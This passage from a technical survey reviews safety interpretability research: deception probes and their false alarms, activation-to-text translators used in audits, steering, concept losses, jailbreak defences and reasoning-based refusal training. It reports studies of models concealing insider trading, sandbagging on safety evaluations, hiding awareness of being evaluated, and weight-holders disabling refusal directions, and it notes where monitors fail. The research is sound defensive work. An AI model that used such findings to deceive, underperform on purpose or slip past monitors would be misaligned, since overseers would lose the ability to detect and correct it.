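Some traits are much easier to steer than others. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) used persona vectors to audit open-weight models, and distinguished between traits that a model shows by default, traits that steering can bring out, and traits that resist steering. Steering toward two traits at once sometimes weakened the effect, but only when the model showed neither trait by default. For some resistant traits, the standard procedure found no direction that worked, but a vector from a related fine-tuned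 model did work. The results show that developers cannot set every trait independently.

### Probes for deception

Reading a concept is often more useful than steering it, and researchers have studied deception most closely. They usually report a probe's AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive answer higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

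Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) fitted a probe to simple facts stated under honest and dishonest instructions, then tested it on situations including a model concealing insider trading and a model deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives the resulting AUROC as 0.96 to 0.999, which is impressive transfer given how much these situations differ from the training data.

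The same probes gave false alarms, sometimes on honest answers. Natarajan and colleagues found that the standard version flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. They also told a model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and asked whether the company had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe classified the answer as deceptive. They suggest that the probe may have been responding to the conflict between the answer and what the role called for.

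False alarms matter more when deception is rare. Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 is deceptive, and a monitor catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of honest answers. About 98% of its alarms would be false.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B in different ways to find out what determines a probe's performance. The wording of the honest and dishonest instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. They then wrote instructions for 16 specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the probes on ten datasets. The standard probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689, the best single probe reached 0.721, and choosing the best specific probe for each dataset gave 0.797.

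The 0.797 figure is optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues picked each probe after seeing its results on the same dataset. Two further tests suggest that the advantage is partly real. A probe chosen on half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% for a random choice. When they generated new examples of each kind of deception, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases, but it was among the top three in only 8. Many of the 16 probes also gave similar scores to the same answers, so they probably detect fewer than 16 distinct signals.

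Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect an intention to deceive, not the content of a statement. Jayabahu cautions that a probe fitted to contrasting instructions learns which instruction the model received, so it can perform well without being able to recognise a lie. The instruction to lie matches actual lying only to the extent that the model obeys. In one of Jayabahu's controls, probes could still tell the instructions apart when the model's answer contained no claim that could be true or false.

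### When a truth probe fails

On one dataset, which pressures models to contradict facts they know, Natarajan and colleagues' standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374. A score below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones. Jayabahu shows that a probe meant to read the truth may score this low because it measures something else, though researchers may conclude that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

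The demonstration uses a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true bit and tell a rival the opposite. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 9B for playing this way until it lied to the rival every time, then fitted a probe for the true bit using only conversations with the ally. On conversations with the rival, the probe's AUROC at the final layer was 0.006.

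With the ally, though, the true bit is always the same as the answer the model is supposed to give. The labels for the two are identical, so fitting a probe to one is the same calculation as fitting it to the other. With the rival they are opposites, and it follows that

AUROC for the expected answer = 1 − AUROC for the true bit.

A probe that scored 0.006 as a truth probe therefore scored 0.994 as a probe for the expected answer. Jayabahu fitted a new probe on conversations with both listeners, where the two labels sometimes differ. This probe recovered the true bit from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000.

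The new probe had the advantage of about twice as many examples, including labelled conversations with the rival. The prompt also stated the secret bit outright, so the probe may have been reading the bit as copied from the prompt. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe fitted on both listeners could not read the bit up to and including layer 16 of Gemma but reached 1.000 at a deeper layer, which suggests that it was not just reading the prompt. However, none of the models Jayabahu tested in this version lied reliably. Jayabahu also does not show that the same confusion explains other researchers' results, including the score of 0.374. The game does establish that a truth probe's failure is not enough to show that the model no longer represents the truth.

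A related problem can arise when researchers fit a new probe for each model or prompt they compare. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B the same game with differently worded instructions. For one wording, a newly fitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 on conversations with the rival, while a probe fitted on another wording had an AUROC of 0.986 on the same conversations. Both probes had been perfectly accurate with the ally. Anyone who looked only at the new probe would have thought that the new wording had reversed the model's representation of the truth.

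Yoo and Skapars reached a similar conclusion with more natural examples. They fitted a deception probe to role-playing scenarios in Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on other kinds of deception. To see whether the probe had relied on the wrong parts of the activations, they split the activations into *principal components*, the directions along which activations vary most. They fitted new probes to the role-playing data using only some of these components.

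| Probe | Reports hiding insider trading | Deliberate underperformance |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to role-playing, whole activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Fitted to role-playing, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Fitted to role-playing, components chosen with labels from the test | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Fitted to the test scenario | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The activations contained a strong signal in both tests (last row). A probe could have found most of that signal from the role-playing data alone if it had used the right components, and 8 to 15 components were enough on average (third row). The components the original probe relied on most did not transfer, probably because they reflected features of the role-playing scenarios.

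A developer who wants a detector for future deception has no labels from the test, so the second row is the more practical result. Yoo and Skapars showed a language model the examples at each extreme of a component and asked it to rate how well the contrast would generalise. Choosing the highest-rated components closed 78% of the gap to the third row for insider trading but only 25% for deliberate underperformance. They did not check whether the model's behaviour depended on any of these components.

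### Why steering fails

Jayabahu also tried steering with the two kinds of probe, and the one that read the truth better was worse at changing the answers. The first test used a Gemma model that had been instructed but not trained to deceive the rival. When the secret bit was 1, adding different amounts of the direction fitted on the ally alone moved the rate of truthful answers to the rival between 16% and 93%. The more accurate direction moved it only between 37% and 52%. In the Gemma model trained to deceive, the more accurate direction made at most 2 answers in 1,000 truthful. The later layers may have been using other information to produce the answer.

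Concepts are often *entangled*, meaning that a change to one also changes another. *Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues) gives the example of a model that reads short biographies and judges whether each person has a six-figure salary. It answers "yes" for lawyers and "no" for painters, but for accountants and lecturers its answer depends on the person's apparent gender. A researcher who contrasted the "yes" and "no" cases would get a direction that mixed occupation with gender, and steering along it could change how the model treats both.

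Goyal and colleagues try to separate such concepts without labels, by assuming that changing just one of them is enough to move the model from one behaviour to another. They prove that the method recovers the right concepts when this assumption holds, but say that no one can verify the assumption for a real model whose concepts are unknown. They also note that methods based on labels are biased towards simple concepts that people already know how to annotate.

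A concept can also have more than one direction. In four of Jayabahu's reward-trained models, the final-layer directions from the two kinds of probe had a cosine similarity of only 0.53 to 0.59, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. Sparse autoencoders may also split a concept across several features. Goyal and colleagues describe a case in which "Einstein" was represented as a combination of features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A developer who removes one direction may leave the concept available through others.

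The same addition can have different effects on different inputs. In Jayabahu's game, a push toward the answer "1" makes the model truthful when the secret bit is 1 and deceptive when it is 0. A developer who tested only the first case would think they had found a direction for honesty. Even when a direction represents the right concept, a fixed α adds the same amount whether an answer already expresses the concept strongly or barely expresses it.

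Increasing α does not always work. In the example with two numbers, α = 20 would move the honest answer from (2, −1) to (18, 11), far from any of the original activations. Later layers would receive input unlike anything in their training, and the model could start to repeat itself or write nonsense. Jayabahu raised the share of truthful answers in one Qwen model to 57% on trials where the secret bit was 1, but the added vector was more than twice as long as a typical activation vector. For some concepts, there may be no value of α that changes the behaviour without damaging the writing, and a simple prompt may work better.

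Steering also creates a security risk. Yoo and Skapars report that Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single direction can control whether a model refuses. If a safety behaviour depends on one direction, someone with the model's weights can switch it off.

### Translating activations into text

All these methods require the developer to think of a concept before looking for it. A newer approach is to train a model to describe activations in ordinary language, so that a person can notice a concept no one had thought to label.

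Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic has become more interested in tools that inspect activations because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down as they improve. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full account of how neural networks work, but now puts more effort into research that could help with safety within about 18 months.

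One such tool is the *natural language autoencoder*, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation vector *h* and writes a short text about it. The *reconstructor* tries to reproduce *h* from that text alone. The verbalizer's reward is higher when the squared distance between *h* and the reconstruction *ĥ* is lower, so a text that captures more of the information in *h* should earn more reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that training was unstable at first, so the researchers began by teaching both models from Claude-written summaries of the text that came before each activation.

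Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the tool in their pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. With it, they found cases where the model seemed to believe it was being evaluated but did not mention this in its output, and they supported these findings with other methods. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's researchers found cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader mentioned in neither the prompt nor the output.

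Impressive examples do not show how often the translations are right. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested translations of activations from the small model Qwen3-8B, using questions with known answers. Qwen was asked to identify an essay writer's native language, a blog author's age group and the period in which a book was written. With almost every phrasing of the questions, Qwen did better when it read translations of its own activations than when it read the original text, so its activations contained information that it did not use when asked directly.

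Other parts of the translations often contain false statements, and the basic reward doesn't require the translations to be true. A verbalizer could even get a high reward by repeating the text the model had been reading, which would help the reconstructor but tell an auditor nothing new. Bazzani and Mossing saw signs of this problem during training. Scores on all their tests improved in the first 100 steps. After that, the reconstructions continued to improve, but the translations became less informative about the book's period and about how Qwen had solved mathematics problems.

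To reduce the false statements, they rewarded claims that a language model could verify against the text and penalized claims that it could show to be false. This substantially improved accuracy when they applied it for the last 50 steps, but using it throughout training made the translations vague and full of hedges. The check also relies on the text, so it can't verify claims about what a model believes or intends, which is what an auditor most wants to know.

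Translations are also weak evidence about why a model did something. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. If Qwen chose the wrong answer, they removed the mark to see whether it had affected the answer, then tested whether the translation revealed this. Neither longer training nor their improvements to the method helped on this test. Karvonen and colleagues had earlier found that translations did not improve predictions of how a model would respond to an edited prompt, compared with reading the transcript alone. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

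Translating activations into text can help show what fine-tuning changed. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) subtracts the activations of an original model from those of a version trained to conceal a secret word, then translates the difference. This revealed the word for most of the models tested. The method detected emergent misalignment better than studying the models' outputs did, but not as well as the best existing techniques.

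*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that is easier to check because an auditor can trace each answer back to the concepts behind it. An encoder reduces each activation vector to 16 active concepts from a list of 32,768, and a language model, the decoder, answers questions about the original model using only those concepts. When the original model refused a harmful request, its stated reason was usually the user's safety, while the decoder's answer mentioned legal liability. The auditors could confirm that liability concepts were active, though this alone does not prove that they caused the refusal. Some concepts are less reassuring, as in one case where the model had assumed that the user was a man and the relevant concepts were descriptions of the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

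Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a simpler tool, the J++ lens, which uses a single linear map at each layer to read out the concepts a model is representing. In their preliminary tests, it recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did.

Anthropic already bases monitors for its production systems on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey considers these tools too unreliable to be the main defence. For now, an auditor can use a translation as a lead to check with other methods, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did, but should not take a reassuring one as evidence that a model is safe.

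## Adding concept labels as a second training task

A developer who looks for a concept in a finished model has to work with whatever encoding the model happened to form. They can instead supply labels while the model trains, by adding a weighted concept loss, which researchers call an *auxiliary loss*:

L = L_task + λ L_concept.

If the assistant's concept output assigns a harmful request a 0.6 probability of being harmful, L_concept is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. With λ = 0.1, this adds 0.051 to the total loss.

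### What the extra loss leaves open

Even when the two losses are added, one set of weights turns the activations *h* into the answer and a separate set turns *h* into the concept prediction. L_concept depends on the second set and on the earlier weights that compute *h*, but not on the first set, so its gradient with respect to the first set is zero. Training on the labels can make harm easier to read from *h*, but it does not directly train the model to use that information in its answer.

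Take the assistant whose *h* has two numbers, *a* for real harm and *b* for an alarming word. Suppose its training data contain only the requests about building a bomb and baking bread. On those requests *a* and *b* are always equal, so each output can use either number:

| Concept output reads | Answer depends on | How do I kill a frozen program? | How do I get into my neighbour's bank account? |
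|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | *a* | labels harmless, answers | labels harmful, refuses |
| *a* | *b* | labels harmless, refuses | labels harmful, answers |
| *b* | *b* | labels harmful, refuses | labels harmless, answers |
| *b* | *a* | labels harmful, answers | labels harmless, refuses |

All four versions have the same training loss, but only the first does what the developer wanted. In the second, the concept output is always right but has no effect on the answer. In the third, both outputs rely on the alarming word and agree, so a developer who only checked that refusals matched the labels would find nothing wrong.

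More varied data can rule out some of these versions, but only if both losses include it. If the developer adds harmfulness labels for the last two requests but no good answers to them, the concept output has to depend on *a*, while the answer can still depend on *b*.

The extra loss may still help, because the two outputs share the layers that compute *h*, and a concept that is easy to read from *h* is also easy to use in computing the answer. The model may not use it, however, so most methods add a further link between the concept and the answer.

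### A dedicated safety output

In *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, Li and Kim (2025) build on their earlier hypothesis that refusal training teaches an implicit classification. They argue that other training goals, such as tone and phrasing, weaken this classification, so the model is less certain how to respond under attack. As evidence, they measured how widely two chat models spread their probability over the 100 most likely next tokens. The spread was narrowest for plain harmful requests, wider when an attacker had supplied the start of the answer, and widest for requests nested inside stories. This fits their account, although stories are also harder to predict than refusals for reasons unrelated to safety.

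Their remedy adds a special token at the start of the input, used only to classify the text as benign or malicious. A small classifier reads the token's final activations, and training adds the classifier's loss to the ordinary loss with a weight of 0.01 or 0.1. During fine-tuning, the special token can attend to the user's request but not to the answer, and the answer's tokens can attend to the special token.

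The classification affects the answer through that attention link and through a rule applied while the model writes. If the classifier labels the request malicious, the system inserts "Sorry, I cannot fulfill your request because" and the model continues from there. If the request looks benign, the classifier keeps checking the latest ten tokens of the answer. After a set number of malicious classifications in a row, at most three in the main experiments, the system inserts the same words mid-answer. Checking less and less often as the answer grew worked about as well as checking at every token, and added less than 20% overhead to running the model.

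Li and Kim applied this method to the base model Llama-2-7B, with some further pretraining, and to the chat model Mistral-7B-Instruct, with fine-tuning only. They tested plain harmful requests, several kinds of jailbreak, and attacks that change the token-sampling settings. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, some attacks succeeded up to 93% of the time. Li and Kim report that this method brought such rates below 1%.

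In a smaller experiment, they ran the trained Llama model without the special token in the input, which disables the classifier but keeps all the other weights. This shows how much of the gain comes from the extra loss itself. The figures are success rates for plain harmful requests from two standard sets.

| Llama-2-7B model | AdvBench (520 requests) | HEx-PHI (330 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.15% | 3.33% |
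| Extra loss, token left out | 1.15% | 3.03% |
| Extra loss, token present | 0.19% | 0.3% |

Without the token, the model was about as safe as one trained without the harmfulness labels. The auxiliary loss had produced a working classifier, but refusals improved only when the classifier could affect the answer. The counts behind these percentages are small (six successful attacks versus one on AdvBench), and Li and Kim did not repeat the comparison with jailbreaks, where the extra loss might have had more effect. Anyone who has the weights can also switch off the protection by omitting the token.

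The attention link has some effect even without the inserted refusals. Li and Kim tested this in a single made-up scenario. They asked the model a harmless question about cooking and, at the tenth token of its answer, inserted text that promised instructions for killing someone. Attention to the special token changed how the model continued, and increasing the weight on that attention strengthened the effect.

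The method was weakest against DeepInception, a jailbreak that hides a harmful request inside several layers of story. The attack succeeded 6% of the time against the Llama model, a higher rate than against a version trained on preferences. The classifier's probability stayed near 0.5 during these attacks, so the results depended heavily on the settings. Acting on the first malicious classification cut the success rate to 2%, and waiting for five in a row raised it to 14%. Having the classifier use the last 20 tokens instead of the last 10 raised it to 16%. The Mistral model responded to one such prompt with a step-by-step discussion of mail fraud.

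A stricter setting will also interrupt more harmless stories, but Li and Kim used attack success as their only measure of safety, so their results do not show how often this happens. They found little change in fluency or in accuracy on ten benchmarks, but they left the special token out of those tests. They also lacked the computing power to test models above 10 billion parameters. For AutoDAN, one of the automated attacks, they reused prompts optimised against a different Llama model. An attacker who optimised prompts against the classifier itself might do better.

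It is also unclear how much the labels add to what a model already represents. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues got ordinary safety-trained models to reassess a harmful answer at any point in the answer by inserting formatting tokens, without new labels or further training of the models.

### Fixing a concept's place in advance

A developer can also decide before training where in *h* a concept should go. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025) does this for the colour red in a very small network. Each input is a colour given as three numbers, for red, green and blue. The network compresses the colour into a vector of four or five numbers, rescales the vector to length one, and is trained to reproduce the original colour from it.

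The training loss adds two kinds of term to the error in reproducing colours. The *anchor loss* applies only to examples with the label "red":

anchor loss = 1 − *z* · *v*,

where *z* is the vector for the example and *v* is the direction reserved for red, here the first axis. An example at 60 degrees to the axis costs 0.5, and one that lies along it costs nothing. The *separation loss* applies to all examples. It averages (*z*ᵢ · *z*ⱼ)¹⁰⁰ over pairs of examples in a batch, which penalises only near-duplicates. A pair with a similarity of 0.99 costs 0.37, while a pair at 0.9 costs less than 0.0001. This spreads the colours out so that removing one does not disturb the rest.

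Only about 83 of the 96,064 training examples had the label, and Fraser and Wielopolski deliberately made the labels noisy, so the same colour might be labelled in one batch and not in another. These labels were still enough to put red on its axis in all 60 training runs.

They then suppressed red by projecting out *v*, with the formula that researchers use on directions they find after training. A vector that lies exactly along *v* becomes zero, which leaves the second half of the network with nothing to go on but its own constant terms. If these produce middle grey, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the mean squared error for pure red, (1, 0, 0), should be

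(0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5²) / 3 = 0.25.

The measured error was 0.284, and red came out as a dark grey. The errors for lime, purple and cyan stayed at zero, while the error for orange increased in proportion to its similarity to red.

Suppression is easy to undo, so they also tried to remove red permanently by zeroing all the weights that write to or read from the first axis. This raised the error by 0.33 for red, but also by 0.34 for cyan. The anchor loss had drawn red to the axis without stopping the network from using the same axis for other colours.

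To keep the other colours out, they added terms that push every example away from the axis. These terms are strong early in training, to clear the axis, and later the anchor loss dominates and moves red onto it. Removing the axis then raised the error for red to 0.343, close to the 0.333 they expected if the model output a random colour for red, and left cyan unharmed. These results come from the most selective of the 60 models they trained. Across all the runs, permanent removal was less selective than suppression and much more variable.

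Knowing in advance where a concept is, and what removing it will do, would be very useful for safety. But these models are toy autoencoders, in which all the information about a colour has to pass through four or five numbers. That leaves little room for a second copy of red. A language model has thousands of numbers per token at every layer, and connections that carry information past each layer. It could satisfy the anchor loss by keeping one copy of a concept in the reserved direction while its answers depended on another copy. The reserved direction would then have the same problem as an unused head.

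Fraser and Wielopolski have not yet tested the method on language models. A later account of the work, *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, lists transformers, the kind of network behind language models, as the most pressing next step and bypass as an open question. It also responds to the worry that training on a model's internals teaches the model to hide them, arguing that the loss only specifies where the model should represent red and never penalises it for representing red. This is a fair answer about hiding, but it does not rule out a second copy of the concept. Labelling text will also be harder, because people disagree much more about whether a passage is harmful than about whether a colour is red.

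### Training a model to state its judgement first

The concept label can also be part of the text the model generates. If an assistant writes "this request asks for help with theft" before it answers, it can use that sentence in producing the answer. Training then applies the ordinary next-word loss to both the judgement and the answer. The hope is that refusals will then depend on an assessment of the request, which they may not do in ordinary safety-trained models. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) found that switching off the attention heads most important for reasoning badly damaged a model's reasoning but had almost no effect on its safety.

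In *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) call their version concept concentration (COCA). They had GPT-4o rewrite the refusals in a training set so that each reply follows reasoning about the request, a list of the concepts in it, a check of which are unsafe, and a decision on whether to refuse. For a request about evading the police, the list includes "evading law enforcement". The training data combined 10,000 harmful instructions with 60,000 harmless ones.

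COCA is also meant to make harmfulness easier to remove from a model's activations. When a curved boundary separates harmful from harmless requests, an edit along one direction leaves some of the difference behind. Plots of Llama 3.1 8B's activations suggested such a boundary for jailbreaks. Yang and colleagues expected that naming the harmful concept would concentrate the information in one direction. After COCA training, the plots showed a cleaner separation.

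The theory behind this is weaker. Yang and colleagues' main theorem is too strong as stated. Under the theorem, any edit that makes activations fully independent of harmfulness must distort them more than replacing every activation with the average would. But suppose *h* has two independent numbers, *a* for harm and *b* for something unrelated, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Replacing *a* with 0.5 and keeping *b* removes all information about harm and gives an average squared change of 0.25. Replacing both with their averages gives an average squared change of 0.5. A second result, that training on both tasks concentrates harmfulness along one direction, applies to a simplified model with separate outputs for the concept and the reply. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real language models lack these separate outputs.

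The experiments are more persuasive. The table shows the average success rate across six kinds of jailbreak, with and without stated concepts in the training data. ReFT and LoFiT train small edits to a model's activations. Rerouting trains the model to scramble its activations when it handles harmful content.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, without | Llama 3.1 8B, with | Qwen 2.5 7B, without | Qwen 2.5 7B, with |
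|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT | 44.3% | 22.4% | 39.5% | 20.6% |
| LoFiT | 44.9% | 10.4% | 40.0% | 16.9% |
| Rerouting | 7.8% | 7.0% | 6.6% | 6.4% |

Adding concept labels helped the first two methods a great deal but barely helped the third, rerouting, which was already the safest. Yang and colleagues object that rerouting can make a model respond to jailbreaks with nonsense. The improvement did not make the models worse at handling harmless requests. With LoFiT, average scores on maths and coding rose slightly, and the Qwen model's refusals of harmless but alarming requests fell from 32.8% to 21.2%. Jailbreaks that disguise the request as code still worked 36% of the time on the Llama model with LoFiT.

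Some of the benefit probably comes from reasoning about safety in general. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (Wang et al., 2025) trains models on reasoning that follows written safety guidelines, without COCA's list of concepts. In Yang and colleagues' tests with LoFiT, that approach averaged 17.1% on Llama and 18.6% on Qwen, achieving most of COCA's improvement.

To test whether the particular concepts mattered, Yang and colleagues replaced them all with one stock phrase, "violation of ethical guidelines". All six attacks then succeeded more often, by 3.5 to roughly 35 percentage points. This shows that specific concepts make better training data, but not that the concepts the trained model writes affect whether it refuses. Testing that would require changing the list partway through a response, for example from "extortion" to "letter writing", and checking whether the model then answers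 instead of refusing. Yang and colleagues describe adding the analysis to unsafe requests. If harmless requests lack it, whether the model refuses could depend on whether it starts an analysis at all, before it has named any concept. The paper has since appeared at the machine learning conference ICML as *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*.

*Deliberative alignment*, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024, is a better-known method of the same kind for reasoning models. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) describes its two stages. The model first learns from examples to recall written safety policies and reason about them. It then goes through reinforcement learning, with rewards from a judge model that takes safety into account. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B was trained this way. When Yamaguchi and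 colleagues asked it how to equip a fentanyl laboratory, it reasoned that the request was disallowed, cited a policy on "Illicit behavior", and refused. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) requires only one sentence from the model, stating whether the instruction has harmful intent.

These methods need someone to write the judgements or the policies, but *AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) needs only a label marking each request as harmful or harmless. A prompt tells the model to reason about safety in one marked section and answer in another, and reinforcement learning then trains it in fewer than 200 steps. The model earns a format reward for using the two sections. It earns a further reward for refusing a harmful request in its final answer, and loses the same amount for refusing a harmless one. On harmless requests, it also earns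 a bonus when a separate reward model scores its answer as more helpful than average.

The reward does not depend directly on the content of the reasoning. If the format reward and the refusal reward are both 1, a model that refuses a harmful request receives 2, whether it first writes a careful analysis or a paragraph of nonsense in the right section. Good reasoning can still increase the reward by making the right answer more likely.

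The results are strong for such a simple reward. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the success rate of PAIR, an attack that uses a second model to refine its prompts, fell from 67.7% to 4.6%, while the share of harmless requests handled correctly rose from 88.9% to 91.3%. The larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also became safer, but its share of harmless requests handled correctly fell from 96.3% to 93.1%, and a Llama model lost 8.3 points on school maths. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues show that words such as "illegal" became more likely early in the response to a jailbreak, which they take as evidence of deeper reasoning. But the prompt asks for a safety analysis, so those words would probably appear whether or not the answer depended on them.

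### Whether the judgement governs the answer

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this on four open reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-20B. They sampled five lines of reasoning for each of 1,946 prompts, then five answers for each line of reasoning, and scored how far each answer complied on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores varied much less once the reasoning was fixed. For GPT-OSS-20B, the remaining standard deviation averaged 0.003, so the answer almost always followed the reasoning.

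This result shows less than it seems to, because the reasoning often ends by stating whether the model will refuse. An answer that matches that statement may not have resulted from the analysis before it. So Yamaguchi and colleagues also cut the reasoning off after each sentence and let the model continue, using prompts on which different lines of reasoning had led to different outcomes. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became settled gradually, as it would if the model were weighing the request. In a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often settled it. The model complied almost completely, with an average score of 0.98, when the reasoning began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", but refused every time when it began with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft". Neither sentence contains a judgement about the request,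 so the outcome depended on phrasing.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, are more pessimistic. They also studied four open models, again including GPT-OSS-20B, and trained a probe on the activations at the first token of the reasoning. The probe predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the outcome rarely changed. The text often seemed to reverse direction, but about 74% of these apparent reversals came when at least 95% of sampled answers already had the same outcome. Turning the reasoning off left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where reasoning made a difference, it made each model either better at refusing harmful requests or better at answering harmless ones, but never both.

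The two sets of findings are compatible. Yamaguchi and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence test used only prompts on which the reasoning was decisive, while Ri and colleagues averaged over a large pool in which many prompts reliably lead to one outcome. Even when a probe predicts the outcome, the reasoning may still matter, since the early activations may shape the reasoning, which then shapes the answer. Most likely, a stated judgement determines the answer in some borderline cases, and in most others the model writes out a decision that its activations had already made likely. Training intended to encourage deliberation may not change this. The trained defences that Ri and colleagues tested mainly made models refuse more requests, including harmless ones, and did not make the reasoning more decisive.

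A judgement can also lose its effect before the model answers. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe to track a model's tendency to refuse during its reasoning, and found that it dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which are fixed and mark the end of the reasoning. The paper attributes the drop to a few attention heads that reduce refusal.

Two recent proposals try to avoid rewarding text that only looks safe. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) classifies a sentence of reasoning as safety-aware only if it recognises the harm and uses that recognition to refuse, stop or redirect. Calling a request illegal and then continuing to plan does not qualify. This excludes empty disclaimers, but the classification still depends only on the text. *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (2026) compares the text with the activations. Its reward is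 1 − |*p* − *q*|, where *p* is a safety score that a detector reads from the model's internal state and *q* is a safety score for the output. A safe-looking answer therefore gets a lower reward when the detector scores the internal state as unsafe. But a model could also raise this reward by changing its activations until the detector gave a higher score, without becoming safer.

### Labels learned from surface cues

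A model's safety judgement can fully control its answer and still be wrong if the labels it learned from were wrong. For their pretraining stage, Li and Kim took labels from Llama 3 Guard, an existing safety classifier. They noticed that it sometimes labelled text harmful merely because it contained sensitive words, and they blame noisy labels for how little that stage helped. Training a model to match such labels rewards it for copying the classifier's mistakes, and a test that used the same classifier would not reveal them.

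Accurate labels can still teach a model a shortcut if the harm in the training examples is always obvious. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Both refused every harmful request stated outright in a long text, but they were less reliable when they had to infer the request from fragments in the text. Their training to respond to explicit harmful requests carried over only partly to inferred ones.

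For some concepts, no amount of labelled text is enough, because the text doesn't contain what makes a request harmful. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026), a position paper about AI systems that take actions for users, argues that when the input leaves out the user's intent and authority, training on inputs and outputs can teach only a surface correlate of safety. The request about the neighbour's bank account may come from a thief, or from someone whose neighbour is in hospital and has asked for help paying the bills. Both would type the same words, so a label on those words can at best record which kind of person usually sends them.

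## Forcing predictions through named concepts

A *concept bottleneck* model predicts a list of concepts and computes its answer from those predictions alone. Adding a concept loss without this restriction does not guarantee that the answer depends on the concept.

Researchers were already recognising faces and animals through named concepts in 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with a simple way to convert an existing network. The developer resizes one layer so that it has one unit per concept, then trains each unit to match its concept's labels. Most later work has followed this design, usually in image classifiers and more recently in text generators.

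### Training the two halves

Call the first half of the network *g* and the second half *f*:

*x* → *ĉ* = *g*(*x*) → *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*).

Here *x* is the input, *ĉ* the list of predicted concepts and *ŷ* the final prediction. The developer needs training examples with labels for both the concepts *c* and the output *y*. The concept loss compares *ĉ* with *c*, and the task loss compares *ŷ* with *y*.

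Koh and colleagues trained the halves in three ways. In *independent* training, *f* learns from the true labels. If an assistant's only concept is "harmful", *f* receives only 0 or 1 during training and learns to refuse at 1. When the assistant is in use, *g* may output 0.6, a value *f* was never trained on. In *sequential* training, the developer trains *g* first and then trains *f* on *g*'s predictions, so *f* can adapt to *g*'s errors. *Joint* training adjusts both halves at once to minimise the task loss plus λ times the concept loss, as in training with an auxiliary loss.

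Now *f* receives only *ĉ*. The gradient of the task loss also passes through *f* into *g*, so joint training can change the concept values if that improves the final predictions. When λ is close to zero, the result is an ordinary network with names attached to one of its layers.

Once the model is trained, a person can correct a wrong concept value by hand, and *f* then computes a new answer.

### Results on knees and birds

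Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. One used 36,369 knee x-rays that radiologists had graded for arthritis from 0 to 3, with ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. The other used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The table gives each model's typical error in the knee grade and the share of birds it misidentified.

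| Training | Knee grade error | Species errors |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
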